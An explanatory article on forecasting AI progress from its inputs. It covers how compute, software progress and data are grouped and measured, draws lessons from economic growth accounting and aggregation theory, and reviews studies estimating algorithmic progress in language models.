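# How the grouping of inputs affects AI forecasts

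## Forecasting AI from its inputs

An input-based forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) uses the growth of the resources that go into AI to predict how far it will advance or how much it will change the economy. Forecasters like the method because the resources are easier to measure than the results. For example, the arithmetic operations in a training run can be counted, but there is no agreed unit for the finished model's capability.

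Almost all forecasts of AI from its inputs use a few broad categories. Forecasts of progress in AI itself use compute (computing power), algorithms and data, while forecasts of the economy use labour and capital. Each category covers many different things. Compute, for example, includes both the chips that train a model for release and the chips that run experiments the company keeps private. Forecasters have to add these things together, and how they do so can change the forecast.

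### How a forecast works

The forecaster chooses an output, lists its inputs, measures how fast each input has grown, combines the growth rates with a formula, and extends the result into the future.

For AI capability, the output is often an index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to place models on one scale this way. One such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

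An input, which economists call a factor, is something that producers use to make an output. The best-measured input to an AI model is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* calculated this number for ResNet, a program that classifies images. Passing one image through the network takes 11.4 billion paired multiplications and additions. Doubling this figure counts both operations in each pair, and tripling the result accounts for the backward pass, in which training corrects the network's settings. Multiplying by the 1.2 million images and by the 128 times that training went through them gives about 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly fifty million times as much.

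Data (the text, images and other material a model learns from) overlaps with compute, though it is usually listed as a separate input. The 1.2 million images are one of the numbers in the ResNet compute count, so training on more data also uses more compute. A forecaster who multiplied the growth of compute by the growth of data would count the images twice.

Measurements of input growth have been wrong before. OpenAI estimated that the compute used in prominent training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than eleven-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, with about ten times as much data, put the doubling time closer to six months, or four-fold growth a year. By then, many other analyses had relied on the faster figure.

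To combine the inputs, the forecaster needs a production function: a formula that gives the amount of output for each combination of inputs. A very simple one is common in AI forecasting:

effective compute = training compute × software factor

The software factor measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability than in some base year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Multiplying a training run's compute by the software factor converts it to base-year compute, which OpenAI compared to correcting dollars for inflation. If software has improved three-fold since last year, a run of 10^26 FLOP today counts as 3 × 10^26 of last year's FLOP. Many papers call this improvement "algorithmic progress",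 but "software progress" is the safer name because better data and engineering also reduce the compute a developer needs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard measure of how strongly an input matters, its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. In the formula above both elasticities are exactly 1, so one percent more training compute gives one percent more effective compute. Other outputs respond far less. In an experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), people did consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with the help of language models. Ten times more training compute was associated with about 6% less time on the task, an elasticity of roughly −0.03.

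The residual is the growth that the measured inputs do not explain. In the same experiment, growth in training compute accounted for 56% of the yearly reduction in task time. The remaining 44% counted as algorithmic progress, which here includes better model designs, better software and users' growing experience. Neither number is very reliable, because the estimated effect of compute has a p-value of about 0.3, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the residual is calculated by subtracting that estimate.

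### Two coarse accounts

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual account of progress at the frontier, which attributes it to compute, algorithmic advances and data. Compute is the hardware, software and infrastructure used to develop and run AI. Algorithmic advances get more performance from the same compute, and can also bring new abilities. Data is the information used in training, and both its quantity and quality matter. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about five-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency two- to six-fold, and datasets 2.5-fold.

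The report also shows how sensitive the last step, extrapolation, is to its starting point. In one passage, the compute of the largest training runs grows 125-fold by 2030, and in another it grows roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Both figures follow from five-fold annual growth, which compounds to 125-fold over three years and 3,125-fold over five.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) combines the drivers into a single growth rate. The paper is a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has grown about three-fold a year. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the paper rounds down to ten-fold growth in effective compute a year. Over a decade, ten-fold annual growth would multiply effective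 compute by ten billion, and 11.25-fold growth would give more than three times as much.

This product leaves out data, which avoids the double counting described above. The three-fold software rate is also a judgement. Genewein and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown, among others, in support of it, but the 44-fold gain over seven years that Hernandez and Brown found is only about 1.7-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty in each factor, which compounds when the factors are multiplied, and they think the true combined rate may well be higher than ten-fold.

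The right list of inputs also depends on the output being forecast. When Genewein and colleagues consider the cost of running a fixed AI workload, they leave out investment, because buying more chips does not make each job cheaper. The remaining inputs, hardware and algorithms, together cut the cost at least four-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

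### A twelve-fold forecast

As a simplified example, suppose that training compute grows 4-fold a year, a little below the 4.4-fold average that Epoch AI finds since 2010, and that software improves 3-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. After three years, training compute has grown 64-fold, the software factor 27-fold, and effective compute 64 × 27 = 1,728-fold. If the first run were the size of Grok 4's, the developer would then carry out 3.2 × 10^28 operations, equivalent to about 8.6 × 10^29 operations with today's software.

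This does not mean that the model would be 1,728 times as capable. Forecasting capability from effective compute requires a further relationship, usually a scaling law, which is an observed regularity between the size of a training run and the model's performance. Bengio and colleagues note that these regularities have held across six orders of magnitude of model size but may break down beyond the range observed so far. Scaling laws also predict technical scores, which may not track usefulness. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 although it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

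The software rate is the weaker of the two numbers. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies whether governments can keep control of advanced AI by regulating compute, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list 3-fold for pretraining, the long first stage of training, and both 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process. So some of the spread comes from what researchers include under "software", but by no means all of it. With compute growth fixed at 4-fold, the choice has these consequences:

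| Software progress per year | Effective compute per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end in Bengio and colleagues) | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| 3-fold (the example) | 12-fold | 1,728-fold |
| 6-fold (high end in Bengio and colleagues) | 24-fold | 13,824-fold |
| 10-fold (highest rate in Cunningham and colleagues) | 40-fold | 64,000-fold |
| 60-fold (highest rate in *The Closing Window*) | 240-fold | 13.8 million-fold |

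Better measurement would narrow this range. It would not by itself repair the other weaknesses of the forecast, which lie in the multiplication.

Multiplying 4 by 3 every year treats the two rates as independent, so that software would keep improving three-fold a year even if compute stopped growing. There is good reason to doubt this, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the rate of software progress as depending on experimental compute, meaning compute for research runs that do not produce a released model, and on how hard new ideas have become to find. In such a model, software grows in the long run in proportion to experimental compute on a logarithmic scale.

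If growth in all compute in the example falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the independent version gives 2 × 3 = 6-fold annual growth in effective compute, or 216-fold over three years. In the linked version, software growth eventually slows too, from 3-fold to about 1.7-fold a year (the square root of 3). Effective compute then grows about 3.5-fold a year, or 42-fold over three years at that pace. It is hard to tell from past data which version is right, because both predict the same thing as long as both inputs grow steadily. The linked version also rests on a strong, explicitly stated assumption that compute, rather than researchers' work, limits progress. Measurements of the two inputs may also not be independent, since some improvements in method save more compute in larger training runs.

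The product also treats all units of an input as alike. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph of text, so a count that adds the two together can grow enormously while the amount of useful material hardly grows. Units of compute also differ, though less. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A single software factor for the whole industry averages over this roughly fivefold difference between companies.

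The forecast also holds constant the mix within each input, and a forecaster who uses a single number for compute would miss coming changes in that mix. Training compute has grown because developers use more chips, use better chips and train for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On that trend, developers reach the limit around 2027, give or take two years. If runs stopped lengthening at the start of the forecast and nothing replaced that growth, compute would grow 4 ÷ 1.4 = 2.9-fold a year, and the three-year total would fall from 1,728-fold to about 630-fold. Epoch AI notes that developers could make up the difference with more chips, but that may become harder too. The leading companies have been expanding faster than the world's stock of AI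 chips, and Epoch AI expects that once they hold a much larger share of that stock, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce chips.

### The same problem in economics

Economists faced this difficulty long before AI forecasters did. In 1957 Robert Solow divided the growth of the American economy between 1909 and 1949 into a part due to capital, a part due to labour and a remainder. The remainder, now called the Solow residual, accounted for seven-eighths of the increase in output per hour of work. Solow attributed it to technical change, an uncomfortable result because nobody had measured technical change directly.

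Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, suspected that the unexplained part of growth came from how economists measured the inputs. With conventional totals of capital and labour, growth in inputs explained 52.4% of the growth in American output from 1945 to 1965, leaving a residual of 1.60% a year. They then corrected the accounts one step at a time. Some corrections dealt with prices and with how intensively businesses used their machines and workers. Others regrouped the inputs. They split the single stock of capital into land, residential buildings, other structures, equipment and inventories, and weighted each by what its services would cost to rent, which lowered the residual from 0.96% to 0.58%. Next they divided workers by years of schooling and weighted each group by its pay, so that in 1959 someone with five or more years of college counted nearly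 four times as much as someone with at most four years of elementary school. The residual fell to 0.10%, and inputs now explained 96.7% of growth.

The size of the effect depends on the period. When the period starts in 1953, the same corrections raise the explained share from 37.3% to 79.2%, leaving about a fifth to technology. The corrections barely changed measured output growth, from 3.49% to 3.59% a year, but nearly reversed the explanation for it. A forecaster who believes the original accounts expects growth to continue as long as technology advances, with or without more schooling and equipment, whereas the corrected accounts imply that growth slows when those investments slow.

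Software progress in AI is a residual of the same kind, and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* calls it "the Solow residual of AI production". A forecaster who divides compute or data more finely may find that part of what was counted as software progress came from an input. If the finer division makes no difference, the coarser grouping was good enough and took less work. Economists have worked out exact conditions under which several inputs can be treated as one, though real inputs seldom meet them exactly. In practice, forecasters need to know which groupings change the forecast and how to identify them.

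## When several inputs can be counted as one

Suppose an AI laboratory makes research progress (R) with three inputs: researchers' labour (L), experimental compute (E) and inference compute (K), which runs the AI models that help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues model the two kinds of compute separately. A forecaster with less detailed data would prefer to predict R from only L and an aggregate, C, a single number that stands for all compute.

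Treating a group of inputs as one is exact if the inputs are used in fixed proportions, if their relative prices are fixed, or if the technology has a property economists call separability.

### Conditions for an exact aggregate

Fixed proportions are the simplest case. If the laboratory always uses one unit of inference compute with each unit of experimental compute, anyone who knows the total also knows both parts, so adding them loses no information. But the fixed ratio describes the laboratory's behaviour, which may change.

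The British economist John Hicks showed in 1939 that several goods can also be counted as one if their prices keep the same ratio to each other and the buyer chooses the mix freely. Total spending on them at those prices then behaves like the quantity of a single good. Compute can meet this condition, because when the same chips can run either experiments or models, a unit of E costs the same as a unit of K. A laboratory with C units of chips then divides them to produce the most research. The best division depends only on C and L, so the amount of research does too, however E and K interact.

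Jorgenson and Griliches find that adding up the quantities of the inputs in a group gives the right growth rate only if all the prices, or all the quantities, grow at the same rate.

Separability concerns the technology and needs no assumption about prices or behaviour. Wassily Leontief set out the condition in 1947: the trade-off between two members of a group must not depend on any input outside it. The trade-off here is the amount of inference compute that the laboratory could give up in exchange for one more unit of experimental compute without losing any research. It equals the ratio of the two marginal products, where an input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. For the laboratory, the condition is

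∂/∂L [ (∂R/∂E) ÷ (∂R/∂K) ] = 0

which means that hiring more researchers leaves the trade-off between E and K unchanged. When this holds, one can rewrite R = F(L, E, K) as R = G(L, C(E, K)), where C(E, K) is an index, a formula that combines the two kinds of compute into one number. It is easy to see why the index requires the condition. If E and K affect research only through C, each marginal product is the effect of C on research multiplied by the effect of E or K on C. The effect of C on research cancels when one divides the two, and L disappears with it. Leontief proved the harder converse, that an index exists whenever the condition holds.

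Sometimes the index is a plain sum, if the units are right. Jorgenson and Griliches give the example of fuel. If the marginal products of different fuels always move in proportion when economists measure fuel by heat content, but not when they measure it by weight, they should add fuels by heat content. Similarly, counting arithmetic operations instead of chips is right only if an operation is equally useful on every chip.

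### When the forecaster uses the wrong index

An index may exist without the forecaster knowing its formula. Suppose that

R = √(L × min(E, K))

where min(E, K) is the smaller of the two quantities. This would be the case if every experiment needed a matching amount of inference compute, for instance because AI models write the code for it and analyse the results. The way E and K combine does not depend on L, so an exact index exists, namely min(E, K).

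A forecaster who has figures only for total compute might instead use the formula √(L × (E + K)/2). Both formulas give R = 1 when L, E and K all equal 1, and they continue to agree as long as E and K grow together, so data from such a period can't reveal the mistake. If K alone then rises to 10, half of total compute is 5.5, whose square root is about 2.3, so the forecaster predicts that research will increase 2.3-fold. Research doesn't actually increase, because the smaller of E and K is still 1.

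This depends on whether the laboratory can move its chips between uses. With eleven interchangeable units, it would give 5.5 to each use and research would increase 2.3-fold, as Hicks's condition implies. The forecast fails if the added chips are suitable only for inference, or if K has risen because better software lets models run on less compute.

### When no index exists

In other cases no formula for combining E and K will do. Suppose that

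R = √(L × E) + K

so that researchers run experiments while AI models do separate research of their own. The marginal product of E is ½√(L/E) and that of K is 1. The trade-off is therefore ½√(L/E), which contains L. When E is 1, an additional unit of experimental compute is worth about half a unit of inference compute in a laboratory with one unit of labour, and about two units in a laboratory with sixteen.

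The problem is clearest with two specific combinations of compute:

| Labour | Research with E = 4, K = 1 | Research with E = 1, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 3 | 4 |
| L = 16 | 9 | 7 |

The small laboratory does better with more inference compute, and the large one with more experimental compute. An index gives each combination of inference and experimental compute one number, regardless of labour, so whatever its weights, it must rank the combinations wrongly for at least one of the laboratories.

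The forecaster could, however, combine labour with experimental compute. The index √(L × E) is exact, because the trade-off between L and E does not depend on K. So the usual categories of labour and compute are not always the right ones, even when the forecaster can use only two. Total compute would become exact again if chips could move freely between the two uses. As long as the laboratory had at least L/4 units of compute, it would then do best to give L/4 units to experiments and the rest to inference, for a total of R = C + L/4.

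### Adding up different firms

Forecasting a whole industry is harder because it means adding up firms as well as inputs. The economist Franklin Fisher studied an economy in which each firm has its own kind of capital, workers can move between firms, and doubling every input doubles output (constant returns to scale). He found that a total for capital exists only if the firms' production functions are identical except for a multiplier on capital. Firm i must produce F(bᵢ × capitalᵢ, labourᵢ), where F is the same for every firm, and the total is then the sum of all the bᵢ × capitalᵢ.

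This works because workers move until one more hour of labour adds as much output in one firm as in another. With constant returns, that extra output depends only on the ratio of labour to adjusted capital. The ratio therefore ends up the same in every firm, and the industry produces as much as a single large firm would. If one laboratory's chips are twice as good as another's, the forecaster can count them double, provided both laboratories rely on chips to the same degree compared with researchers.

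The formula √(L × E) + K can also describe two laboratories, one where researchers run experiments and one that is fully automated. Each laboratory has only one kind of compute, so neither needs to aggregate it, but the industry as a whole still has no exact total for compute. *Aggregation in Production Functions* (Felipe and Fisher, 2003) surveys the research on the conditions for aggregation and calls the problems "insurmountable".

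### Weighting inputs by their cost

Even when an index exists, nobody can observe its formula directly. Economists usually infer the weights from what firms spend.

The reasoning starts from a firm that produces its output as cheaply as possible. If a dollar spent on researchers added more output than a dollar spent on chips, the firm could save money by hiring more researchers and buying fewer chips. It stops when a dollar adds the same amount everywhere, so that each input's price is proportional to its marginal product:

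price of E = λ × marginal product of E

where λ is the cost of one more unit of output. Multiplying both sides by E gives the firm's spending on E. With constant returns to scale, every input's quantity times its marginal product adds up to exactly R, so total cost is λ × R. Dividing spending on E by total cost cancels λ:

cost share of E = (E × marginal product of E) ÷ R

The right-hand side is the elasticity of R with respect to E. If an input accounts for 30% of costs, increasing it by 1% therefore raises output by about 0.3%. Without constant returns, cost shares still give the relative sizes of the elasticities, but not their sum.

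Within a group, each member's weight is its share of the group's cost, and the growth of the aggregate is the weighted average of the members' growth rates. Suppose a laboratory has ninety junior researchers and ten senior ones, and each senior earns nine times as much as a junior. The juniors together cost as much as the seniors together, so each category has a weight of one half. If the laboratory hires one more senior, its headcount rises by 1%, but the number of seniors rises by 10%, so its weighted labour input rises by half of that, or 5%.

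The method fails when firms do not minimise their costs. In the earlier example with min(E, K), after K has risen to 10, inference compute makes up ten-elevenths of the compute bill if prices are equal. Cost shares would therefore give it by far the largest weight, but its elasticity is zero because a little more of it adds nothing. This laboratory is wasting money, since it could give up nine of its ten units of inference compute without losing any research. Real firms may have better reasons for not using the cheapest mix, such as a shortage of chips, a long contract or a purchase made for future needs.

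Jorgenson and Griliches rely on the same assumption, that relative prices match relative marginal products. They acknowledge that a more general theory could allow for increasing returns and for markets out of balance, but it would need another way to measure the marginal products. Data on AI spending are also scarce. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns is how laboratories divide their research budgets among people, data, experimental compute and inference compute.

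### The dispute over the shrinking residual

Jorgenson and Griliches reduced the American residual from 1.60% to 0.10% a year, largely by applying cost weights. Replacing plain sums with cost-weighted indexes for the broadest categories (labour and capital as inputs, consumption and investment goods as outputs) lowered the residual only to 1.49%. Applying the weights to finer categories within capital and labour lowered it far more. Together, the two steps accounted for about two-thirds of the fall.

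Most of the rest came from adjusting for how intensively businesses used workers and machines, which lowered the residual from 1.41% to 0.96%. The evidence for machines was thin. Jorgenson and Griliches had data on how heavily manufacturers used their electric motors, and assumed that all capital, inside and outside manufacturing, followed the same trend.

In a reply to the paper, the economist Edward Denison disputed the conclusion that growth in labour and capital explained almost all of postwar growth. Ramey (2021), in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity*, describes how the two sides moved closer over the next five years. Jorgenson and Griliches revised their estimates and attributed a much larger part of growth to productivity, though the treatment of capital remained in dispute. In *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, Griliches looked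 back on the criticisms, especially those of the adjustment for intensity of use, and still sympathised with the paper's main argument. The episode is good evidence that finer measurement can shrink a residual, but in the revised estimates the residual no longer came close to disappearing.

Denison had also raised a more basic objection before the 1967 paper appeared. New knowledge raises output by making some input more productive. If economists count that gain as an increase in the input, knowledge disappears as a source of growth, however much it contributed. Jorgenson and Griliches answered that they had not done this. They considered an adjustment for quality legitimate only if it rests on separate evidence, such as the relative prices of different machines.

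AI forecasters need the same rule. If they measure the quality of training data by how well the resulting models perform, and then count better data as more data, data will explain a great deal of progress by definition.

### Good fits that prove little

A forecaster might hope to avoid these theoretical conditions by checking whether an aggregate fits the historical record. Anwar Shaikh, in *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, shows why a good fit can be empty. The argument, which Shaikh first published in 1974, begins with a fact of accounting, that the value of output equals wages plus profits. Per worker, this is

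output = wage + (profit rate × capital)

If s is the share of profits in output, it follows that

growth of output = [(1 − s) × growth of wage + s × growth of profit rate] + s × growth of capital

So far this is only arithmetic and holds for any economy. Now suppose that s stays constant. Adding up the growth rates over time gives

output = B × c × capitalˢ

where c is a constant and B collects the growth in square brackets. This has exactly the form of a Cobb-Douglas production function, a common formula in which each input has a constant elasticity. Its elasticity for capital even equals capital's share of income, as the theory of cost shares predicts. Yet the derivation has assumed nothing about how the economy produces anything.

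Shaikh illustrated this with an invented economy whose figures for capital and output per worker spell the word HUMBUG when plotted on a graph. He gave it the profit shares from Solow's study of American growth. After he removed the growth in B, a Cobb-Douglas function explained 99.3% of the variation in what remained, with an elasticity for capital of 0.34, the same as the average profit share. Solow's real data had given an elasticity of 0.353, with an average profit share of 0.35.

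Solow replied that the invented economy fails a stricter test. When he fitted the same kind of function but required technology to improve at a steady rate, the fit was very poor and more capital appeared to reduce output. Shaikh answered that nothing in the theory requires technology to improve steadily, and fitted a more flexible curve for B. But that curve uses sixteen parameters to fit thirty-eight data points, and it explains 68% of the variation after correction for its flexibility.

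Solow's reply has some merit, since steady improvement is a real restriction that an aggregate can fail to meet. But the original fit still doesn't count as evidence, because Solow had removed the residual before fitting the curve.

Effective compute can be circular in the same way. If a forecaster sets each year's software factor to whatever value makes training compute match the observed capability, the product of training compute and the software factor will fit the past perfectly under any definition of compute. The fit is informative only if something else determines the software factor, such as separate experiments or an assumption of steady growth that could turn out to be false.

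### Why rough aggregates often work

Fisher thought the conditions for an exact aggregate "far too stringent to be believable", as Shaikh quotes him, and in 1971 he used simulations to test how much violating them matters in practice. In each simulated economy, several industries made the same product with the same kind of labour but different machines. The industries had Cobb-Douglas production functions with different elasticities, so no exact total for capital existed. Fisher built an approximate total by weighting each industry's machines by their average return over the twenty years of a run. He then fitted a single production function to the whole economy and checked whether it gave the right wages.

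Across 1,010 runs, a single Cobb-Douglas function often fitted output and predicted wages closely when labour's share of income happened to stay roughly constant, even though the true relationships were far from any such function. Fisher concluded that the constant share explained the function's success, not the other way round.

Shaikh thinks the same algebra also produces these results. Labour's share differs between the simulated industries but never changes within one, so the overall share stays roughly constant when each industry's proportion of total output changes little. The aggregate worked in runs where the mix of industries was stable. This supports forecasting with broad categories in stable conditions, but gives little reason to trust them through a large change.

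How large a change is too large depends on how easily the inputs replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements, which work best together, if it is below 1. Suppose again that L and E equal 1 and that only K grows. The table compares the forecast from total compute with the true gain in research in two cases. In the first, the elasticity is 0.5 and the correct index is 2 ÷ (1/E + 1/K), which is a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function. In the second, the elasticity is zero and the correct index is min(E, K), as before.

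| K rises from 1 to | Forecast from total compute | True gain, elasticity 0.5 | True gain, elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 22% | 15% | 0% |
| 10 | 135% | 35% | 0% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the total is almost exactly right for a 10% change in K. It overstates the gain by about half when K doubles, and by a factor of almost four when K rises ten-fold. A forecaster who expects only small changes in the mix therefore doesn't need to measure E and K separately, unless the two inputs must be used in nearly fixed proportions.

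### Signs that an aggregate is failing

The most important warning sign against counting several inputs as one is a changing mix within the group. Jorgenson and Griliches trace errors of aggregation to such changes, which occur when members of a group grow at different rates. A simple count understates the input's growth if the more productive members grow faster, and overstates it if the members are complements and only one of them grows. A forecaster can check for a changing mix without a production function by using separate figures for each member, which for AI research compute are experiments and inference.

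Forecasters who know the prices can also measure how much the change matters. Suppose a laboratory spends 80% of its compute budget on experiments and 20% on inference. Experimental compute then doubles at an unchanged price, while inference compute grows ten-fold and its price falls to a tenth. Total compute has grown 3.6-fold at the old prices but only 2.2-fold at the new ones. If the laboratory minimises its costs, and an index exists that doubles when both kinds of compute double, the true growth lies between these figures. The grouping would do little harm if the gap were narrow, but with a gap this wide, the choice of prices alone could decide the forecast.

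Comparing laboratories can show that inputs are not separable. If a unit of experimental compute substitutes for more inference compute in laboratories with many researchers than in those with few, the trade-off between the two kinds of compute depends on labour, and no single index of compute will be right for all the laboratories.

The residual may also be misleading when the mix of inputs changes. In the example where K alone rises to 10, research stays the same while the forecaster's formula predicts a 2.3-fold gain. Someone who attributes the difference to technology would conclude that the laboratory's research methods had become 57% less productive, although the methods had not changed.

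## Separating training compute from software progress

Nobody can observe software progress directly, so forecasters infer it from capability and training compute. The usual model is the formula for effective compute, which Cunningham and colleagues write as

C = A × T

where C is now capability, T is training compute and A is the software factor. The capability scale is one that would rise in proportion to compute if software never improved. A is then the residual, C ÷ T. If capability has risen 12-fold and compute four-fold, software must have improved three-fold.

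Any history of AI progress can be divided into gains from training compute and gains from software, so some researchers assume that software improves at a steady rate for everyone, and others run experiments on individual methods. The experiments suggest that much of the measured progress would not have happened without growing compute.

### Assuming a steady rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the rate from about 231 language models dating from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. Their starting point was a scaling law:

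loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To account for software progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage every year, even if the real ones stay the same. They then looked for the growth rates that best explain why later models do better than earlier ones of the same size.

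Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the growth rates of effective model size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective model size doubled every 12 months and effective data every 24 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

The study also found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is 2.8-fold progress a year, usually rounded to three-fold, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement of language models than software did.

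Later papers often quote a total of 22,000-fold progress for 2012 to 2023. The study's median estimate, a halving every 8.4 months, gives about 20,000-fold over ten years but more than 50,000-fold over eleven. The total is also very sensitive to the rate. Over ten years, it ranges from 380-fold to 17 million-fold across the confidence interval.

The estimate covers only pretraining. It also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues did try versions in which the exponents of the scaling law vary, and these predicted held-out models about as well.

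### Testing methods one at a time

If software improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to name the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure the effect. They started from a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. For each component, they compared how much compute the old and new versions needed to reach the same loss.

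| Newer method | Older method | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network (pre-RMSNorm) | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters during training | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

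The gains were small, and they overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but it was 7.9 times as efficient. For four changes made since 2017, the same calculation predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but the combined gain was 1.33-fold.

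Their explanation is that developers design components to work together. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers is likely to overstate the total gain for the same reason.

Some inventions are hard to test in small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for these from other studies. The estimates are about two-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, three-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. Including them brings the total to 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is 290 times larger.

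### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the Transformer's advantage changes with scale. In both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Even a difference this small makes the Transformer's advantage grow as compute increases. To match a Transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about T^1.39. When the Transformer's compute rises ten-fold, the LSTM's must rise about 24-fold, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of about 2.4.

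The 7.9-fold advantage in the ablation experiments therefore applies only at one small scale. The advantage was 29-fold at the best performance that Gundlach and colleagues compared, and by extrapolation it reaches about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. The advantage from changes made to the Transformer since 2017 does not grow with scale in this way. Without those changes, the exponent is 0.089, almost the same as in the modern version.

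A second scale-dependent improvement came from changing how developers divide compute between larger models and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for larger models. With ten times as much compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after one of their models. Following the older rule wastes little compute in the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, but it wastes more in larger runs.

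Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from the first rule to the second reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels, which is within the two- to four-fold range that Ho and colleagues found for the largest models. They derived this figure from formulas rather than new training runs. They also assumed that developers followed the first rule before adopting the second, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether that is true.

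Extrapolated to 2023, when a large training run used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gains are:

| Source of the gain | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352-fold |
| Switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold |
| Scale-independent improvements, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold |
| All together (before rounding) | 3,360-fold |

The total corresponds to 2.1-fold progress a year. Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the total. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Better data, errors in the extrapolation or many small inventions that nobody tested could explain the gap.

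A developer with little compute would have benefited much less from this progress. At 10^16 FLOP, the same methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over the whole period. Gundlach and colleagues note that ten years of hardware improvement at the pace of Moore's law would have brought a larger, 32-fold gain.

### Progress relative to what?

When an improvement depends on scale, the rate of software progress also depends on the older method with which forecasters compare it. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more compute but with no change in method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as compute follows its historical trend. Its advantage over an ordinary ("dense") Transformer, which uses the whole network for every piece of text, stays at two-fold. If the advantage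 over the LSTM starts at 100-fold, the record looks like this:

| Year | Compute saved relative to an LSTM | Compute saved relative to a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 163-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 433-fold | 2-fold |

Both columns are correct, although nobody has invented anything after year 0. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, describes the resulting error, in which forecasters mistake one method's growing advantage for a steady supply of new methods. Choosing a reference is like choosing between old and new prices when adding up inputs. The choice makes a large difference only if the method's advantage changes with scale.

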